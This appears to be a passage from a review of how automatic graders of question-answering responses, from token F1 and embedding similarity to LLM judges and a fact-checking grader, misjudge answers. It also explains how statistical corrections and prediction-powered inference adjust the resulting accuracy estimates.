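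This also explains token F1's poor result in the table. At a threshold of 0.3, a response that contains a one-word reference passes only if it is at most five words long, but the prompt asked for complete sentences. Longer references allow longer responses, which may be why the best threshold differs between sets of questions as well as between models.

Length also affects cosine similarity, probably because a sentence's vector reflects the words around the answer too. Santilli and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a response's length and the grader's verdict was −0.6 for token F1, −0.5 for cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.4, and about zero for the LLM judge.

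The best threshold also depends on the share of correct responses. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L F1 did much better with a threshold of 0.1 than with 0.3, but on SimpleQA the reverse was true. Small models get most SimpleQA questions wrong, so a low threshold can mark many more wrong responses as correct.

The token F1 thresholds that Yu and colleagues fitted also differed between model families. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking every model for a short answer in the same format, but should still recheck the threshold for each new model.

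### How grader errors change the ranking of confidence measures

Ilia and Aziz wanted to know what these errors do to research that depends on the graders' verdicts. Their case was confidence measures, which estimate how likely a response is to be correct. They compared seven:

- the probability the model assigns to its whole response
- the same probability adjusted for length
- predictive entropy, which measures how much ten sampled responses vary
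- semantic entropy, which first groups those samples by meaning
- semantic confidence, the share of samples that do not contradict the response
- P(True), the probability the model assigns to its response being true when asked
- verbalised confidence, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is

They ranked the measures by AUROC, the chance that a correct response gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, first using the human labels and then using each grader's verdicts. For four of the 12 sets, the table shows the rank under the graders' verdicts of the measure that came first under the human labels, averaged over the graders in each group.

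| Responses | Truly best measure | Rank with good graders | Rank with medium graders | Rank with bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | Semantic confidence | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | Verbalised confidence | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous), Llama 8B | P(True) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| AmbigQA (unambiguous), Llama 3B | Length-adjusted probability | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

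Across all 12 sets, the best measure had an average rank of 1.7 with good graders and 4.4 with bad ones. In nine of the sets, its average rank with bad graders was between 4.4 and 6.4.

Bad graders can also make a poor measure look excellent. On Qwen 7B's TriviaQA responses, predictive entropy was the worst of the seven measures, with an AUROC of 0.67. With bad graders, its AUROC averaged 0.96 and its rank averaged 1.3, so a researcher who relied on them would probably have chosen it.

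### Random errors and biased errors

Purely random errors would not normally cause such reversals. If a grader's errors have nothing to do with the confidence scores, Santilli and colleagues' derivation simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *a* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *b* is the share of rejected responses that are wrong. For the invented grader, *a* = 55/70 = 0.79 and *b* = 25/30 = 0.83, so their sum minus one is 0.62. A measure with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.75, and one with 0.70 would appear to have 0.62, so the gap between them shrinks but their order stays the same.

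The ranking of confidence measures changes when the same property of a response affects both its grade and its confidence score. Length is the clearest example. The probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities, so it falls as the response gets longer. Token F1 also falls with length. A long correct response therefore tends to get low confidence and be graded wrong, which makes the measure look better at predicting errors than it is.

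Santilli and colleagues tested this by using response length alone as a confidence measure. Length was competitive with real confidence measures when word-overlap or embedding-based methods graded the answers, but ranked last when the LLM judge or AlignScore graded them.

Ilia and Aziz's results partly fit this explanation. In the three sets where the best measure still ranked first or second with bad graders, that measure was the response's probability, with or without the length adjustment. But the adjustment should remove much of the effect of length, so something else, such as a preference for common wording, is probably involved too.

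Chance also affects the results. A grader that never accepts a wrong response has a grader F1 below 0.3 only if it accepts fewer than 18% of the correct ones. In a set with 60 correct responses, that is at most ten, and an AUROC based on so few is very uncertain.

A high grader F1 does not guarantee a good ranking either. Ilia and Aziz found that graders with F1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9 still differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human ranking of the measures. On Llama 8B's TriviaQA responses, ROUGE-L's errors seemed to hurt verbalised confidence more, while GPT-5.4 mini's seemed to hurt the response's probability more. They therefore recommend checking a grader against the human ranking as well as the human labels.

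Sometimes a grader's error rates alone seem enough to cause the wrong choice of confidence method, and it doesn't matter which responses the grader gets wrong. Feng and colleagues shuffled their graders' scores among responses with the same dataset, model and human label, which keeps the error rates but moves the errors to different responses. One grader that had led to the wrong choice still did so in 46% of the shuffles, about as often as in its original runs.

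Researchers can also make their own method look better, even by accident, through their choice of grader. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) picked the most favourable grader for each of 14 uncertainty measures. One measure, the probability of the response's least likely token, ranked in the top three in 50% of cases with these graders, compared with 12.5% with an average of several LLM judges. Even answer length, used as an uncertainty measure, rose from 31% to 56%. They recommend calculating the AUROC separately with several LLM judges and averaging the results. In their tests, using four judges roughly halved the random variation.

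### How often researchers check their graders

Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on confidence in generated text, published from 2020 to March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing. They counted these ways of deciding whether a response is correct (some papers used more than one):

| Method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 26 | 39% |
| Word overlap, such as ROUGE-L or token F1 | 19 | 28% |
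| Exact or approximate string match | 14 | 21% |
| Semantic similarity, such as cosine similarity | 11 | 16% |
| Not identifiable | 7 | 10% |
| Human labels | 6 | 9% |

They count 61 papers (91%) as using automated scoring, including the seven whose method they could not identify. Only 14 of these (23%) checked the automatic verdicts against human ones.

Of these papers, those that used ROUGE and stated a threshold set it between 0.3 and 0.7, but ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.5 had a κ of zero in Santilli and colleagues' test. Some of these thresholds may have suited the responses in the original papers, especially if the prompts contained examples of short answers, but readers can't know this without human labels.

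Checking a grader doesn't have to take long. In Ilia and Aziz's experiments, 100 labelled responses per set were enough to tell good graders from bad ones, though perhaps not to distinguish between graders of similar quality.

### Picking the closest option

All these comparisons use reference answers without distractors, so they test threshold scoring and answer matching. They don't show how the three methods compare at picking the closest option. Closest-option scoring needs no threshold, which removes the main cause of token F1's and cosine similarity's failures here. But it adds distractors that may share most of their words with the key, and different graders may do better at it.

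No published study appears to have used all three methods to pick the closest option for the same responses. *A, B, C, or Stable?* comes nearest. It compares an LLM matcher with a program that tries exact matching, then looks for an option within the response, and finally uses embedding similarity. It does not test token F1. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions.

| Model | Letter answer | Options visible, LLM matcher | Options visible, embedding matcher | Options hidden, LLM matcher |
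|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 59.4 |

When GPT-4.1 mini had seen the options, the embedding matcher and the LLM matcher gave nearly the same score. For Qwen, the embedding matcher's score was 14 points lower, partly because the program could not score many of the responses and counted them as wrong. When the models had not seen the options, accuracy fell sharply for all of them with the embedding matcher, but much less with the LLM matcher.

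The study has no human labels for the matches, so some of the LLM matcher's lead could come from solving the questions itself.

A full comparison would need free responses to multiple-choice questions, scores from all three methods and human labels for a sample of the responses. Much of this material already exists. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had 14 models answer 2,576 medical exam questions without the options, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with the key. Mean accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 82.3% when the models saw the options. They released the judge's verdicts, and every question has its original distractors, so other researchers could use token F1 and cosine similarity to score answers to the same questions and have people label a sample.

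## Which correct answers graders reject and which wrong ones they accept

Feng and colleagues tested graders against the facts rather than against a reference answer. Most of the comparisons so far rely on the reference being correct, so they can't show what happens when it is wrong or incomplete.

Their responses came from EVOUNA, a dataset introduced in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). It contains five systems' answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. The systems include GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and most of the answers date from April 2023. Wang and colleagues labelled each answer by comparing it with a list of references, and they kept some lists that contained factual errors. One question asks where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 answered that they live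 in a poor part of town called the East Side. Bing Chat gave the same location but also mentioned Tulsa, and the annotators marked only its answer correct.

### How the test worked

Feng and colleagues drew 998 EVOUNA responses, one per question, spread evenly over the systems and the two question sets. About half are correct according to EVOUNA's labels. Every grader scored all 998 responses before people labelled 400 of them.

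The 400 responses included all 167 on which the group's own grader, FactForm, disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges. The other 233 were drawn at random from the remaining 831. Because this overrepresents disputed responses, the analysis weights each of them by 1 and each of the others by about 3.6 (831/233).

Two annotators looked up the facts without seeing the references or any grader's score. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.85 on the random responses but only 0.50 on the disputed ones. After a third person settled the disagreements, 272 responses counted as correct and 112 as incorrect. The other 16 gave no real answer or could not be decided.

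The table shows each grader's strict error (correct responses rejected), lenient error (wrong ones accepted) and balanced error. The last column shows the score each grader would give a model with a true accuracy of 80%, calculated from these errors.

| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error | Score for a model that is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 | 15% |
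| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 | 28% |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 | 58% |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 | 76% |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 | 73% |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 69% |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 68% |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 | 65% |

BEM's estimate is closest to the true accuracy of 80%, even though BEM misgrades far more answers than the judges do, because at that accuracy the correct answers it rejects nearly offset the wrong answers it accepts. A model that is right half the time would score 62% under BEM.

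### Errors of the word-matching graders

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong response, but it rejects any correct one that puts the answer in a sentence. Containment accepts most of these because it only requires a reference answer to appear somewhere in the response. It still rejects paraphrases and correct answers missing from the reference list.

The table counts token F1 as a partial score, which raises its strict error. Correct responses scored 0.33 on average and wrong ones 0.07, so a correct response lost about two thirds of a mark on average for its extra words. Despite the low scores for correct responses, token F1 usually ranked them above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.806, where 0.5 is chance. With an AUROC that high, some threshold must bring the balanced error down to 0.31 or less.

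Containment, which checks whether the reference appears in the response, had an AUROC of 0.829. For a yes/no grader like this, AUROC equals one minus the balanced error. Containment separated right answers from wrong ones better than token F1 did across all thresholds, probably because it ignores length.

Rejecting correct answers can also change how systems rank. On Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues' annotators marked 73.0% of ChatGPT's answers correct, compared with 68.9% for FiD, an older system that reads retrieved passages. Word matching put FiD ahead, 59.2% to 57.9%, even though it required FiD's answers to match a reference answer exactly and ChatGPT's only to contain one.

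In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues found that such errors can also lead to bad decisions about when a model should decline to answer. Two models answered questions and stated their confidence, and exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers while accepting none of the 26 wrong ones. The group then chose rules for adjusting the confidence by comparing their Brier scores on the exact-match labels. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), so lower is better. The chosen rules improved the score by 0.239 when measured with exact-match labels but worsened it by 0.103 when measured with human labels. If a system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, these rules would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 responses and only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the rules worsened the Brier score by 0.017, a difference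 small enough to be chance.

### BEM and PEDANTS

BEM and PEDANTS are small models trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Both cost far less to run than an LLM judge.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced BEM, short for "BERT matching". The researchers took SQuAD questions and asked raters whether an answer that differed from the reference could replace it without losing important information or adding anything misleading. They then trained BERT, a small text-reading model, on 9,090 of these ratings. BEM takes the question as input along with both answers, so it can accept "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" when the question asks what types of teachers are retiring.

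On new SQuAD pairs, BEM agreed with the raters about 90% of the time, compared with 83% for token F1 at its best threshold. BEM is probably lenient on EVOUNA because SQuAD answers are phrases copied from a passage, while chat models write sentences and add details of their own. Bulian and colleagues noticed that BEM generally accepts more specific answers, even though a generative model may have invented the details. About 70% of the training pairs were equivalent, which may also have taught BEM to accept answers too readily.

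PEDANTS uses rules from quiz competitions. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, adapted seven of them, such as accepting well-known aliases and requiring exact dates. The program works in two steps:

1. Two classifiers predict the type of question (who, when, where and so on) and which rule applies.
2. A third classifier combines those predictions with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves, and decides whether the answer is correct.

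PEDANTS can accept one answer and reject another that has the same token F1. "Joseph Biden" scores 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and PEDANTS should accept it as an alias. "2021" also scores 0.5 against "Jan 20, 2021", but PEDANTS should reject it because the question asks for a date.

All three classifiers use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The training data combined BEM's examples with new ones from GPT-4, which also assigned the question types and rules. PEDANTS contains no factual knowledge, so it probably misclassifies some wrong answers as acceptable aliases or extra detail.

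### Why the judges rejected correct answers

All three LLM judges used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with instructions to rely only on the reference list. They rejected correct answers two to seven times as often as they accepted wrong ones.

The main cause was the references. About 30% of the sampled responses labelled incorrect in EVOUNA were correct, whereas only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. One question asks for the largest city in Ohio. The reference list gives Cleveland, so the yes/no judge gave "Columbus" a zero, although Columbus is now larger. Another asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The list gives Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the judge rejected "Melbourne".

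Feng and colleagues estimate that responses like these make up about 22% of the factually correct ones in the sample, enough to account for most of the judges' strict errors. The group's earlier development data also support this. On 26 correct responses that EVOUNA had marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

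However, the sample exaggerates the problem because EVOUNA marks half of its responses incorrect, compared with about a fifth of the full dataset. If the 30% and 4% figures also hold for the full dataset, the references would miss only about 8% of correct responses, and the judges' strict error rates would be lower.

Judges do not always follow the reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade by the new references. When the replacement was a random answer of the same kind, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges' most common error was to reject responses that matched the new reference, apparently because it contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and a Qwen3 model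 lost far less when it reasoned before grading.

Random replacements are often absurd, and most judges' performance dropped less when the wrong answer was plausible. The results still suggest a trade-off, because a judge that follows its references will also follow outdated ones, and a judge that overrides them will sometimes be wrong.

### A grader that looks up the facts

FactForm is Feng and colleagues' attempt to fix the gaps in the references. It grades a response as follows:

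1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, then summarises the results in a short note. It does not see the response, so the response can't influence the search.
2. A judge reads the question, references, note and response, and fills in a form. It records whether the response commits to one answer, whether that answer matches a reference and, if not, whether the note supports it. If the note does not settle the matter, the judge may use its own knowledge.
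3. A program converts the form into a score. A reference match or support from the note earns 1, and a contradiction earns 0. Less certain cases fall in between, such as 0.75 when only the judge's own knowledge supports the answer. A false statement about the very thing asked cuts the score to a quarter.
4. The final score is 90% the form's score and 10% the judge's estimate of the probability that the response is correct.

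The response "Columbus" scores 1 because it is marked on the form as supported by the note, even though it doesn't match the reference. FactForm had a strict error of 0.082, a lenient error of 0.073 and a balanced error of 0.077. Its AUROC was 0.985, compared with 0.930 for the best judge.

The improvement came from responses that EVOUNA marks incorrect, where FactForm's balanced error was 0.156 and the judges' were 0.316 to 0.346. On responses that EVOUNA marks correct, the yes/no judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 compared with 0.244. FactForm can also accept a wrong answer when its own note is loosely worded. A gale is force 8 on the Beaufort wind scale, but one note gave a range of 8 to 9, and FactForm accepted "9".

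Looking up facts accounted for only part of the improvement. Without the note, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.087, which was 0.025 lower than the best ordinary judge's. The form lets the judge use its own knowledge, which the ordinary judges' prompts did not allow. Adding the note to those prompts lowered the ordinary judges' balanced errors to between 0.095 and 0.097, so an evaluator can get about half of the improvement without the form.

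FactForm cost about $0.0034 per response, roughly four times as much as an ordinary judge. Its designers also ran the test, wrote the judges' prompts and recruited colleagues and acquaintances as annotators. They reduced the risk of bias by fixing the method and criteria in advance and hiding the scores from the annotators. FactForm's advantage in balanced error depended on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the 285 labelled responses that all four graders scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051 for the ordinary judges, a difference that could be due to chance. FactForm still ranked the responses better than the ordinary judges did.

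### Correcting a measured accuracy

The correction that turned a measured 70% into 60% in the earlier example of 100 responses has this general form:

corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy − lenient error) / (1 − strict error − lenient error)

Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It also works for averages of partial scores, such as token F1. For the model in the table, it changes the average token F1 of 0.281 to (0.281 − 0.069) / 0.265 = 0.80.

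The division also magnifies random error. If the measured score is one point too high by chance, the corrected score is 1.3 points too high for the yes/no judge but 5.9 points too high for exact match. When the two error rates add up to nearly 1, the correction is useless.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which subtracts the grader's average error on human-labelled responses:

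PPI estimate = measured accuracy − (grader's acceptance rate − human acceptance rate, both on the labelled responses)

In the 100-response example, the grader accepts 70% and the humans accept 60%, so PPI subtracts 10 percentage points. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Their formulas give the following standard errors, the typical size of the random error, when the 100 responses are the only labelled ones and the grader has scored an unlimited number of others:

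| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.9 points |
| PPI | 4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 4.0 points |

With this grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than averaging the 100 human labels alone. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues work out when that happens. If the two error rates are equal, the correction can beat human labels alone only if both are below about 15%. At 10% each, it does so only when the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots met the condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier test.

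The Rogan–Gladen estimator does have an advantage when the labelled responses come from a different model. Suppose the same grader scores a new model that is 90% accurate. Its measured accuracy is 86.25%, which the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects to 90%. Subtracting the old 10 points would give 76.25%, which is wrong because the grader's average error changes with the model's accuracy. PPI therefore needs new labels for each model, while the formula can reuse old ones if the grader's rates of strict and lenient errors stay the same.

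An evaluator who only needs a pass or fail can adjust the limit on the failure rate instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set, then uses them to calculate the share of responses the judge would be expected to flag if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. If the judge flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good responses, a limit of 10% becomes 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 13.5%.

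### When the error rates differ between models

As noted earlier, reusing one set of error rates is risky when comparing models. The lenient error cancels out of the difference, which leaves:

corrected difference = measured difference / (1 − strict error − lenient error)

For any grader better than chance, the denominator is between 0 and 1, so the correction can widen the gap between two models but never reverse it. If the grader scores the worse model higher, the corrected scores will also favor that model, by a wider margin.

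*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows this happening on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning but not its final answer letter or the answer key.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's strict error | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Judge's lenient error | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 69.9% | 82.6% |
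| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma is actually about 5 points better, but the judge scored it 13 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so the wrong result also looked certain. With a second judge, the shared correction put Gemma 22 points behind.

No method gave an accurate estimate with a judge this poor. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its 15-point gap was too large.

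The problem can also appear when the error rates look similar. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's overall quality did not differ clearly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

A judge that sees the answer key makes fewer errors, so the distortion should be smaller. But it can still matter if, for example, the yes/no judge from the EVOUNA test has a strict error 5 points higher for an 80%-accurate model than for the model used to estimate the error rates. By the study's bias formula, the 80%-accurate model's corrected accuracy would then be 0.8 × 5 / 0.775 ≈ 5 points too low, which is enough to reverse many comparisons.

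One reason for such differences is that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. A judge that uses its own answers as the key therefore accepts many of another model's mistakes. Grading this way inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates for each pair of model and judge.

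A reference answer should reduce this effect, but an incomplete reference can create another. The grader would reject "Columbus" from a model with current information and accept "Cleveland" from one with outdated information. The strict error could then be higher for the better-informed model.

Correcting the scores with human labels can't fix this if the labels follow the same references. The 998 sampled responses are about 52% accurate by EVOUNA's labels and about 64% accurate by Feng and colleagues' fact-based labels. A correction based on EVOUNA's labels would estimate the 52% figure, however many labels it used.
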